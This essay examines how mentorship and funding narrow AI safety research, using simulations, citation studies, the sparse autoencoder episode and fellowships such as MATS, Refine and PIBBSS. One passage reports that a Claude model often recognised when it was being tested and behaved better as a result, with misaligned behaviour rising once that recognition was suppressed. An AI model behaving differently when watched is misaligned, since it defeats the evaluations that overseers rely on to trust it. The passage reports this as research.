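Spreading out can make sense even when some agendas are better than others. In the example, A is twice as likely to be right as B, and B still deserves 40 of the 100 researchers. But B's share shrinks as its odds get worse, and once A is about 28 times as likely to be right, all 100 should work on A. The argument therefore supports pursuing only agendas with a reasonable chance of being right, and the field still has to judge what a reasonable chance is.

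Mentors may misjudge how likely each agenda is to be right, and if they learned from each other, they may all misjudge it in the same way. This strengthens the case for variety when mentors are overconfident. If they believe agenda A is 28 times as likely to be right as agenda B, when it is only twice as likely, they will put nobody on B when it should have had 40 people.

Another objection is that an agenda may need a critical mass of researchers. Research on a new kind of interpretability might require software, datasets and enough colleagues to check each other's results. Suppose an agenda with fewer than 60 people gets nowhere. A field of 100 can then support only one agenda, and the 40 people working on B would achieve nothing. The field's chance of success would be 52% with the 60–40 split and 58% if everyone worked on A.

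Critical mass matters less as a field grows. A field of 1,000 people could have several hundred working on each of two agendas. Critical mass also matters less for work that one or two people can do, such as a proof or an analysis of a law, than for experiments that need a large team. AI agents that write the code may also reduce the number of people those experiments need.

Researchers may also not have time to wait for an unpopular agenda to mature if very capable AI arrives within a few years. Suppose the field in the example has only a fifth of the time it expected, and progress depends on the total years of work. Then 100 researchers can do only as much as 20 could have done before. The extra value of one more person on A never falls far enough to make B worthwhile, so everyone should work on A. This is a serious argument for concentration, and it doesn't depend on anyone being biased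 or closed-minded.

Kidd replies that AI could do much of the work on slow agendas. Some would take people decades, but AI systems might do that work in a short period, provided that researchers have already worked out what needs doing. In the example, agents that multiply each researcher's output by five would make up for having a fifth of the time, and the best division would return to 60 and 40. The reply is more convincing for agendas with quick feedback, such as those whose results a computer can check, than for those where people must slowly judge whether the work is any good.

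Kidd thinks that AI safety has too often put its effort into whichever agenda looked best and that a portfolio is much better. But he still considers the central agendas the best bets, and he doesn't want every agenda to get an equal share. He would advise researchers who are good at developing an existing agenda by experiment not to drop it to look for a new paradigm. He thinks new agendas come mostly from experienced researchers. His position is consistent with the example, in which the more promising agenda keeps the larger share. It also means that a high effective number isn't a goal in itself.

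AI safety agendas often complement each other, contrary to the argument's assumption that they are rivals. An agenda that would achieve little alone can therefore be worth staffing because it makes another one effective. Control, for example, is useful mainly if attempts to align a model have failed, and tests for dangerous capabilities help show when control is necessary. MATS made a similar point in its winter 2023–24 retrospective, saying that the value of one more mentor depends on which others it has already chosen.

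### When everyone sees the same results

Researchers can also narrow a field by learning from each other too quickly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this, most fully in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated scientists repeatedly choose between an established method whose success rate they know and a new one that may be better. Each uses whichever method currently looks better, then updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Scientists in tightly connected communities agreed sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse method.

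The reason is that scientists stop testing a method once they give up on it. Suppose the established method works 50% of the time and the new one 60%. Three laboratories each try the new method ten times, and drop it if it works in fewer than half of the trials they know about. If they pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that bad luck makes all of them drop the better method, and nobody will produce the data that could correct the mistake. If they don't share results, each laboratory has a 17% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all three do is only about 0.5%.

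Zollman's real-world example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a large study found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it. If more researchers had missed or ignored the 1954 study, some might have found the bacteria sooner.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reran the simulations and found that sparse communication helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the community was small, each scientist had little data, or the two methods were nearly equally good. Otherwise it just slowed everyone down.

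Choosing an agenda in AI safety seems closer to the hard case, because the field is fairly small and evidence about whole agendas is scarce. Researchers can run thousands of trials on narrower questions, such as which of two probes detects more lies, so they have little to gain from withholding results. Fellows could share experimental results freely but be slower to adopt each other's opinions about which agendas are hopeless.

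### The argument over insularity

Critics say that AI safety is too closed for such variety to survive. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which a small circle of donors funds much of the research and training, and many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area work, live and socialise with each other. It argues that such a community can mistake groupthink for truth, and that research therefore clusters in a few areas. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, whose popularity Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attributes to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

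Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's largest donors and, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, has funded MATS. The article discloses these funding links, and if anything they make the criticism more credible, because the outlet had a reason to go easy on its funder's other grantees. But the evidence for clustering consists mostly of interviews and social ties, and the article doesn't report how many people work on each agenda.

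Insularity and homogenization can also occur separately, since a closed community could pursue many agendas and an open one could crowd into a fashionable topic. Interpretability shows some of both. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic work and reinvent existing methods, which is a sign of insularity. But Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe describe demand from students and funders drawing academics into the same topic, which became crowded because the field was open to outsiders.

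The usual defence of close ties is that they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to check a stranger. This helps explain why MATS gives weight to references from AI safety organisations. Choosing people with known connections is sensible for each person who hires, but if everyone does it, people with unfamiliar ideas will have trouble finding anyone to vouch for them.

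MATS at first described its 12 advisers only by field and type of employer. A commenter replied that such statistics don't let outsiders check whether the chain of trust deserves trust, and asked for names. MATS answered that anonymity made the ratings more honest, but it later named ten of the 12. At least five of the ten (Nanda, Hobbhahn, Perez, Buck Shlegeris and Lee Sharkey) are among the MATS mentors whom Kidd listed in 2026, and Hobbhahn is also a former MATS fellow. MATS ignores advisers' ratings of themselves, but it can't as easily remove any preference they have for their own kind of research, and in a small field it would be hard to find experts without one.

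In the comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Akash, who works in AI policy, argued that MATS had too much interpretability and too little governance. MATS had noted that fellows wanted to work at the large AI companies partly because those companies had leading teams in the fellows' research areas. Akash replied that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows, so the fellows' interests result from its own choices. Kidd had partly conceded this, writing that fellows' wish to continue with their agendas might be unsurprising, since they had been selected to work on them.

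Kidd said the problem in governance was a shortage of mentors. MATS had approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security, and seven had expressed interest. Other fellowships were already using much of the available talent, and some governance researchers might not want to be associated with the community around MATS.

That explanation was reasonable in spring 2024, but it doesn't fit the following winter, when 15 people applied to mentor in governance and strategy and MATS accepted six. By 2026, Kidd was instead saying that the selection committee, which had grown to between 20 and 40 people, tended to rate governance researchers low, even though many of its members worked in governance. He thought that good governance research was harder to do and that technical work offered more promising directions. He also pointed out that other programmes specialise in governance,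 so a small share at MATS doesn't necessarily mean a small share in the field.

Kidd may be right about all of this. But the committee's opinion is now largely what limits governance at MATS, and MATS has said that the committee may be biased, so it still keeps some places for variety. Neither Kidd nor the critics have shown that the committee's low ratings predict worse research. To find out, MATS would have to compare the later work of mentors admitted on high ratings with that of mentors admitted for variety.

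## How trainees inherit their mentors' errors

A shared blind spot is an error or omission that a mentor and their trainees have in common, so that none of them notices it. Spreading a programme's places across many tracks doesn't prevent this, because fellows on different topics will still miss a mistake if they all learned the same wrong assumption. Fellows on the same topic can sometimes correct each other. For example, ten fellows who all train probes to detect deception may disagree about whether a probe measures a model's beliefs or just detects suspicious wording, and the sceptics may catch a mistake that the others miss.

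Most MATS fellows, whatever their track, run experiments on today's language models. This makes sense only if the first truly dangerous systems will be broadly similar to those models. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks they will be, and writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that anyone who expects AI to change radically should be less excited about nearly all experimental safety research, not just the team's own. Others can argue with this assumption because the team states it openly, but it could become a blind spot for fellows whose mentors teach the experiments without mentioning it.

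### What shared errors cost

Suppose N researchers each judge how promising an agenda is, and the field goes by their average. Each judgement is off by a random error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/N, so the average gets steadily more accurate as more people join. If any two researchers' errors have a correlation of r, the variance is instead

σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

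M independent researchers would do equally well if σ²/M equals this amount, which gives

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

For 100 researchers whose errors have a correlation r of 0.3, M is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured this correlation in AI safety. M cannot exceed 1/r, so recruiting another 900 people with the same correlation would leave it at about 3.3. Reducing r to 0.1 among the original 100 would raise M to about 9.

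The formula is about errors, not opinions. Researchers who agree because the evidence is clear lose nothing by agreeing.

The damage also depends on which researchers share errors. Suppose the 100 researchers belong to ten groups of ten, each trained by a different mentor, and errors correlate at 0.3 within a group but not at all between groups. The 100 then provide as much information as 27 independent judges. So trainees who copy their mentors do limited damage if the mentors make different mistakes, but much more if the mentors also learned from each other, as many in AI safety have.

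### How weak methods spread

Bad research habits can spread through a field even if everyone in it is honest. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, showed how with the simulation that O'Connor later adapted to study risk-taking. In it, 100 labs test hypotheses, and only 10% of new hypotheses are true. Labs can publish positive results on new hypotheses but not negative ones. Each lab puts some level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, into avoiding false positives. Effort takes time, so in each round a lab starts a study with probability

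1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

A lab that detects true effects with probability W will mistake a false hypothesis for a true one with probability

W/(1 + (1 − W)e)

Two hypothetical labs both detect 80% of true effects. The careful lab, with an effort of 75, has a false positive rate of 5% and starts a study in about 62% of rounds. The careless lab, with an effort of 15, has a false positive rate of 20% and starts a study in about 76% of rounds. Over 100 rounds of testing new hypotheses, the careful lab can expect to publish about 8 papers, 3 of them wrong, and the careless lab about 20, 14 of them wrong.

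As in O'Connor's version, labs with more credit start more new labs, and here each new lab inherits its parent lab's methods with slight random changes. Careless labs publish more, so their methods spread. In the simulations, effort fell steadily and the share of published findings that were false rose, although no lab cheated or decided to lower its standards.

Replication slowed the decline in effort, but effort still fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit earned for a new finding. Frequent replication can make careful labs do better on average. But the top labs were careless ones that had been lucky not to get caught, and top labs started most of the new labs.

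Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences. For small effects, average power was only 24%, and it didn't improve between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated warnings. This fits their simulation, but researchers may also have run small studies because large ones were too expensive. Their simulation, like O'Connor's, assumes inheritance instead of demonstrating it. They also acknowledge that careers seldom depend on the number of papers alone.

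In AI safety, effort often means testing a new method against a strong baseline, the best simple alternative. A fellow who skips this test is more likely to have an impressive result within 12 weeks, and a mentor who also learned to skip it won't ask for it. A fellow can be mentoring others a year later, so a bad habit could pass through several generations of trainees in the time one doctorate takes.

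### When the same people confirm a claim

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested whether findings from close-knit communities are less reliable. They collected published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene, and compared them with a large set of automated experiments. They counted a claim as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

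Pairs of papers about the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they didn't. Disagreement was about ten times as common between independent teams.

The main analysis covered 2,493 claims, each supported by more than one paper. Claims were less likely to replicate if a few scientists had written a large share of the papers. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have a 52% chance. The model also predicted that a claim with many supporting papers, all from a centralised community, would replicate only about as often as a claim from a single paper. We would expect something similar from the formula for correlated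 errors, since many papers that share the same errors provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

The link may not be causal. An effect that appears only under unusual conditions might attract a single specialised group and fail to replicate elsewhere, even if the group had described it correctly. Danchev and colleagues measured shared authorship rather than mentoring. However, a mentor who keeps publishing with former trainees would produce this kind of centralised community.

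Outsiders could correct a community's errors, but they may stay away while its leader is active. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the field, while other scientists published 8.6% more on average. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

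Because these deaths were mostly unrelated to the state of the field, they provide better evidence than a comparison of fields with and without stars. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position a bit too long. But highly cited papers by newcomers show that other scientists valued what the newcomers added, which doesn't prove that the star had been wrong. The collaborators may also have written less because they lost funding or equipment, not because they lacked ideas of their own. Still, a mentor could protect a blind spot both by training people who share it and by deterring people who don't.

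### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have recently lost much of their enthusiasm for a method that mentors and trainees had worked on together, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). As a language model processes text, each stage produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers had hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one concept, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. An SAE is a second network, trained to undo this by rewriting the activations x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

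x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each d is a pattern, and each f is how much of that pattern is present, which is nearly always zero. In a common version, training minimises the squared difference between the two sides plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the amounts, which keeps the number of patterns in use small. Researchers then look at which texts activate a pattern and try to name the concept. If this worked well enough, they could see what a model was representing without knowing in advance what to look for.

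Hoagy Cunningham, who worked on SAEs as a MATS trainee in 2023, co-authored one of the first papers to apply them to language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published that October, made the method much better known. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and supervised MATS fellows who used them. While studying why models make things up, two of these fellows, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, found SAE patterns that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. They could adjust these patterns to make the model invent an answer or claim not to know something simple. No count of trainees' SAE projects seems to have been published, so it is hard to say how far mentors drove the enthusiasm.

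Some researchers saw problems with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) early. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually left the model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq suspected that many people missed this because papers reported the drop in performance on a scale that made it look small. Nanda replied that the point seemed true and that researchers didn't know how to judge an SAE's quality, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

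### Tests against simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They had tried to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. They had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable concepts to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, but SAEs did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority.

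Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment didn't measure how well an SAE splits a model's activations into concepts. Even an SAE that did this perfectly might not produce a better classifier, because a classifier that relies on a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. Another commenter thought the test was unfair because the researchers had started with a human concept and labelled examples of it. Linear probes are good at learning from such examples, while SAEs are supposed to find concepts that nobody has labelled.

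These are good objections to treating one experiment as decisive, but the DeepMind team had other reasons. Several other practical tests had failed, including attempts to make models forget information. SAEs also often missed concepts or split them badly. The successes looked contrived or were limited to discovering unexpected things.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under conditions where SAEs seemed most likely to help, such as when examples were scarce, labels were often wrong, or test data differed from training data. SAE probes didn't consistently beat simpler methods. Simpler methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding misleading correlations in datasets, a task where SAEs had at first looked good.

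In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe being fooled repeatedly by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. This disappointed them because, as they put it, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Their final results were substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. With weaker baselines, the team could have published a more exciting paper sooner. Finding strong ones takes the kind of effort that careless labs skip in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

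They also warned that a good reconstruction may be weak evidence that an SAE is useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with artificial data in which the true concepts were known. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts. A researcher who checked only the reconstruction could have thought the method was working.

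### The evidence for superposition

The reason for building SAEs may rest on a more basic error. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found that an image model seemed to spread a car concept over a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. It was the only such example they published and the only one Cammarata ever saw. He now says that no later neuron retrieves the combination, and he knows of no other published case that fits.

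Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer had seemed interpretable, which Cammarata blames on its architecture and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Language models also look easier to interpret. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the neuron responses had one main function, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

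Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other evidence also supports superposition, since Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that small artificial networks can store concepts this way. But if Cammarata is right, researchers spent years trying to separate concepts that were mostly separate already, partly because of a single misread example.

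That would be a much clearer case of a shared blind spot than the choice of SAEs as a method. One could also trace how it spread, because Olah taught Nanda, who has since taught many fellows. A trainee who learned to use SAEs had little reason to check the 2019 example.

### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues explained why they had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. They said they had made "significant tactical errors" in their SAE research. They had judged SAEs by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations with few patterns, without knowing how good a reconstruction had to be. They felt they had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could do what they hoped.

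Nanda and colleagues' main example of a better approach came from a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it could often tell that it was being tested. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that was linked to recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best version of this direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues say that in 2024 they would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of task easier.

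Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda of breaking networks down into interpretable components, which is what SAEs were meant to do. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey attributes the change largely to new needs, so it isn't simply a judgment of the old agenda. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so it is more urgent to monitor what happens inside a model. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in several recent incidents.

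The two teams' decisions shouldn't count as two independent judgements either. Nanda learned interpretability at Anthropic, his team used Lindsey's work as its main example, and Lindsey commented on a draft of the team's post. If the two teams' errors had a correlation of 0.5, again an illustrative figure, the teams would count as about 1.3 independent judges under the formula.

### Error, bet or correction

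Trying SAEs was probably reasonable, since nobody knew in 2023 whether they would work, and a method that revealed a model's concepts without labelled examples would have been very valuable. Nanda's team still considers them a powerful tool for discovering things researchers hadn't thought to look for. It stopped prioritising them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

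The team says the way researchers measured progress was a mistake. Some people in and around the team had already noticed the problem, but it took practical tests to change the team's direction. In 2024, Bushnaq publicly criticised the usual way of reporting reconstruction, and Nanda agreed. Nanda and colleagues also credit their Google DeepMind colleague Rohin Shah with being right about many of these points well before they were, and thank several others who had made them earlier, including Stephen Casper and Buck Shlegeris.

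It is less clear that trainees inherited the mistake. They helped introduce SAEs, so some of the influence ran from trainees to mentors. The same results may also have excited junior and senior researchers at the same time. Nanda and colleagues think interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. Mentors could teach that preference, but people who already have it may also be more likely to choose interpretability.

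Both established and junior researchers produced the contrary evidence, often together. Smith and colleagues' results came from the DeepMind team that had invested in SAEs. The probing paper's two first authors, Kantamneni and Engels, were at MIT, and their co-authors included Nanda and the MIT professor Max Tegmark. The author list doesn't show who first insisted on stronger baselines, but Nanda at least co-authored a paper that undermined his own team's research. This is very different from the fields that outsiders entered after a star researcher had died.

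Trainees had also found some relevant evidence much earlier. In the same discussion as Marks, a commenter recalled results from MATS in 2023 on much simpler ways of finding a concept in a model. Subtracting the average activations for one set of examples from the average for another worked very well for both recognising the concept and steering the model, but these results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper. They couldn't have settled the question, because the trainees hadn't compared the method with SAEs, which were only just emerging. Still, researchers could have used them as a strong baseline two years sooner.

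The field corrected itself fairly quickly. About 17 months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and DeepMind's negative results, whereas researchers took about three decades to reconsider bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers. But the correction so far is mainly about how useful SAEs are. If Cammarata is right about superposition, the more basic error lasted from 2019 until one of the two people who made it went back to check.

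The new approach could also create a shared blind spot. Nanda's team recommends setting a time limit on open-ended exploration, often two weeks, and dropping a project if no practical test can confirm its insights. One commenter objected that this steers researchers away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team replies that researchers can use the two-week mark to decide whether to continue, and that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how much. A fellow who learns the two-week rule without hearing about that disagreement may give up on ideas that the mentor would have pursued.

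## How fellowships could be designed and tested

A fellow whose mentor recommends the two-week rule would probably hear the case against it sooner from someone who works differently. Organisers could therefore give each fellow a second mentor who works on a different research agenda.

### A second mentor

A fellow could have a second mentor who meets them every other week to ask why the project is worth doing but doesn't supervise it. This mentor could also write a reference, so the fellow's next job would depend less on one person's approval.

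A second mentor helps more when their errors are less correlated with the first mentor's. By the formula for correlated errors, two mentors count as about 1.2 independent judges if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, and about 1.8 if the correlation is 0.1. A second interpretability researcher from the same group as the first would therefore add little.

The evidence on having dissimilar mentors is indirect and mixed. Liénard and colleagues found an advantage in it, but Wuestman and colleagues found that it was also risky. The trainees in these studies had years to make sense of conflicting advice, whereas a fellow has weeks, so the first mentor should probably keep the final say on the project.

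The time required is modest. An hour every two weeks for 120 fellows comes to 720 hours over 12 weeks, or about seven hours for each of 100 mentors.

No large AI safety fellowship seems to do this as a rule, but MATS described a less demanding version in 2023. Fellows generally shared an office with their own stream, so MATS tried to split streams up for housing and discussion groups, and it invited seminar speakers with opposing views. Several fellows also switched mentors during the programme when their interests diverged.

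### Starting on a side interest

A mentor could start fellows on one of the mentor's secondary topics. The mentor would know enough to help but have fewer settled opinions, and a good fellow might soon know more about the topic than the mentor does.

The main evidence for having fellows work on a mentor's side interest is Xing and colleagues' work on successful trainees, which is weak evidence because it doesn't show who chose the topic. Fellows would also get worse supervision. If tacit knowledge is the main benefit of staying close to a mentor, as Ding and colleagues concluded, a mentor has less of it to offer on a side interest.

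Junior mentors may be the best ones to try this design with. *Picking mentors for research programmes* reports an impression that junior mentors more often want collaborators to help develop their research, while senior mentors want people to run experiments or people who can find their own direction. In the comments, one junior mentor offered projects close to topics they were already thinking about, based on a mix of their own ideas and the fellow's. If a mentor has published too little to have secondary topics, organisers could ask for a question the mentor would like answered but isn't working on.

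### An extension with a new question

Fellows could also choose their own question after the main programme, when they know more. The best evidence for this is the Japanese survey that linked practice at framing questions to more novel research later.

At MATS, fellows who want to use the extension to leave their mentor's agenda must ask that mentor to endorse the move. Reviewers from other streams could judge the new question instead. Some of the questions they approved would fail, and fellows who changed direction would probably publish less in the first few months.

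A longer extension would help too. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) writes that "Connectors", who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new agendas, would ideally train for 12 to 24 months. MATS offered about six months at the time, including its extension, though its extensions and residencies are now long enough. But more time won't change how fellows are selected, and Kidd also said that MATS chose them to fit established mentors' preferences, not for their original ideas.

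### Outside critics

In 2023, MATS required fellows to submit a research plan one month into the in-person programme. The plan had to name the danger they were trying to reduce, explain how the project would reduce it, and list outputs and deadlines. PIBBSS asked its 2023 fellows for three reports, including a pre-mortem, in which the fellow imagines that the project has failed and works out why.

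The PIBBSS organisers believe the reports improved both the quantity and quality of the research. They may be right, but in the same year they also added a six-week residency and recruited fellows with about three more years of research experience on average, and either change could have produced the improvement.

It is also unclear how much outside reviewers notice that mentors don't. MATS found that reviewers' scores for research plans correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings of the fellows, and that the correlation had fallen over successive cohorts. The reviewers may be catching problems that mentors miss, or their scores may be mostly noise. MATS could find out by checking whether reviewers' scores or mentors' ratings better predict an outcome that neither group decides, such as whether a project's main result holds up when tested against a strong baseline.

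A critic whose research area is too far from the fellow's may not understand the plan. One commenter on *Picking mentors for research programmes* thought fellows should be able to explain their project to any other MATS mentor or fellow in about three minutes. Another replied that this would be bad advice in mechanistic interpretability, where many good projects need a lot of background. A critic who uses similar methods for a different agenda would be a reasonable compromise. Such a critic could have asked a fellow working on sparse autoencoders which simpler method they planned to compare the autoencoders with.

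The timing of criticism matters as much as the choice of critic. A month into a 12-week fellowship, a third of the time is gone, and few fellows will want to hear that they should start again. Reviewing each plan in the second week, with two critics spending two hours each, would take 480 hours of critics' time for a cohort of 120 fellows.

### Places for neglected agendas

MATS already keeps some mentor places for variety. A programme could go further by setting aside a fixed number of places for agendas that few people work on and having specialists choose the mentors.

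The main drawback is that some of these places would go to weak agendas, and it is hard to tell which. Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, in part because it supports speculative basic research that AI companies and MATS neglect. He admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate such research and preferred to defer to experts. He also wrote that the AI safety job market had little demand for Connectors, so a fellow who takes a reserved place may have trouble finding a job afterward.

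Neglected research may also come too late to be useful. A commenter on Kidd's post argued that this is true of agent foundations. If AI improves slowly, companies will use easier methods, which will probably be good enough. If it improves very fast, those methods will fail, but companies will already be relying on them. Kidd answered that the theory could matter if governments halted work on superintelligence and researchers used AI to study alignment during the halt, because people would need existing theory to judge what the AI produced. The commenter thought this was the best argument for the research, but that the field could wait for the halt before starting. Waiting would save money, but training people in a difficult theory takes years, so a field that had trained no one would lose much of the halt to training.

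### Refine

A reserved place still requires a mentor with an agenda, whereas agenda incubators are for people who have no agenda to join. Conjecture, an AI safety company, hosted an early incubator called Refine in 2022, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that the field needed many more conceptual approaches and that the available mentoring mostly led people into a few existing ones.

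Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, wanted to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas". He looked for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking and chose five. They had no individual mentors. Shimi discussed his own ideas about the alignment problem with them and gave feedback on theirs.

A few weeks after the cohort finished, Shimi scored the result as zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had moved to field-building, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment.

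By other standards, Refine did well. All the participants said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, and they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Bloom's *Refine* (2022) lists some of the posts, including Paul Bricman's proposal for tying an AI model's internal representations to human ones.

Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities that already supplied much of the field, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for wanting to start on conceptual alignment immediately, coping with the strains of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes, since each participant needed to improve on at least one of these. Finally, he thought participants should have begun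 with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in it, because he spent much of his mentoring time translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

He did not run a second cohort because doing it properly would have taken more effort, other programmes were growing, and he thought his own research was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal, since training people to find new agendas leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, and he already had a plan for working on it himself.

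Five people are too few to show that incubators don't work. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, which would make an incubator very worthwhile, there would still be a 59% chance that all five failed. Shimi also judged them within weeks, when even a good agenda might have been little more than a few blog posts. His account is more useful for explaining what went wrong, especially in recruitment, than for estimating how often incubators succeed.

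### PIBBSS

PIBBSS looked for the people Refine had missed. In its first year, 2022, it received 121 applications, gave about 60 applicants a work task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20 fellows. About five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and the rest from fields such as biology and economics. Sixteen of the 20 had little or no exposure to technical discussions of AI risk.

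Before the PIBBSS fellowship, fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. They then worked for 12 weeks under 14 mentors and went on two retreats. PIBBSS also offered weekly check-ins, research help and a shared office in Prague.

PIBBSS judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. Neither figure comes from a neutral judge, and fellows had published little by the end of the fellowship. The organisers suspected that academic fellows were saving results for papers when a blog post would have got them criticism sooner.

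Fellows made more progress on projects close to their own fields. Projects on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds made up about half the total, and roughly half of those gained momentum. These projects involved questions and vocabulary similar to those the fellows already worked with. Applying evolutionary theory or physics to the training of language models was harder, and the fellows who managed it tended to know some machine learning beforehand. Fellows with little research experience also struggled and needed more structure.

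PIBBSS recruited mostly late-stage doctoral students and postdocs for its 2023 fellowship. It took 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and let a handful of fellows work without a mentor if their idea was exciting and they had shown they could work independently. The organisers thought this arrangement went well and could ease the shortage of mentors, but they had chosen the fellows most likely to do well without one.

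The 2023 projects were varied. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed using strict liability and punitive damages to make AI companies liable for risks too large to insure. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, looked for abilities that groups of language models have and single models lack. Martín Soto searched for an algorithm that would meet several requirements of updateless decision theory, in which an agent sticks to the policy it would have chosen before learning certain facts. Soto found one that met many of the requirements but not all the important ones.

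Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, was not entirely happy with the research from its first two years. In the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ammann says many intriguing theories never led to anything practical because nobody had found a way to test them. PIBBSS responded by adding some projects on machine learning experiments, and Ammann favoured giving these a 10–15% share. It also began supporting a few people for longer as research affiliates.

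Kidd worried about this change because he thought PIBBSS should "embrace the weird" and that moving towards mainstream interpretability would be a mistake. He also wanted it to publish how it chose applicants and research. Lucas Teixeira, then its research director, replied that it still aimed to find new concepts and that quick tests on current models help people do so.

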